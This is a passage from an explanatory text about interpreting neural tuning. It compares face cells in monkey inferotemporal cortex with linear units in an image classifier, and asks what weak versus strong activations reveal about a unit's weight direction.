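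Butts and Goldman also count as variability anything about the stimulus that the researcher isn't measuring, so a network unit can be noisy in their sense even though it usually gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. A unit that responds to one property and little else is like the low-noise cell, and its middling activations should be the most useful for finding small differences in that property. If many other things affect the unit, only its strongest activations may be clear enough to interpret.

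Responses below the maximum can reveal tuning that the strongest responses don't, as studies of face cells in monkeys and other primates show. Researchers named these cells after the images that excite them most and then studied them almost entirely with faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded responses to hundreds of objects instead. The cells responded to these objects to different degrees, and the researchers could use those responses to predict how strongly a cell favoured faces. They also learned things about the cells' tuning that responses to real faces didn't reveal.

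These graded responses depend on more than how facelike something looks to people. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that face cells responded slightly more to objects in which people often see a face than to ordinary objects that people had rated as equally facelike. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells also respond to non-face objects placed above a body. The title describes this as a mistake, but the cells might instead represent something like "what is where a face should be". The experiment alone can't show which interpretation is right, for the same reason that the example of the cow at night can't.

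A newer study limits how much the weaker responses can explain. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of image features, which gives the cell a direction much like w. They estimated this direction once from the responses to faces and again from those to objects.

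The directions for faces and objects were uncorrelated overall. They agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, when both pointed towards faces in general. The direction for faces then changed within 20 milliseconds, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one face area, the direction for faces clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. New sensitivities also appeared that helped distinguish one face from another. Responses to objects can therefore show how a cell helps detect a face, but not how it later helps tell faces apart.

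Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on units from an image classifier. The directions estimated from faces and from objects were correlated, as expected for units with a single fixed w. Every non-zero activation a of such a unit satisfies w·x + b = a, so a weak activation on a clock constrains w just as a strong activation on a face does. An activation of zero shows only that w·x + b is not positive.
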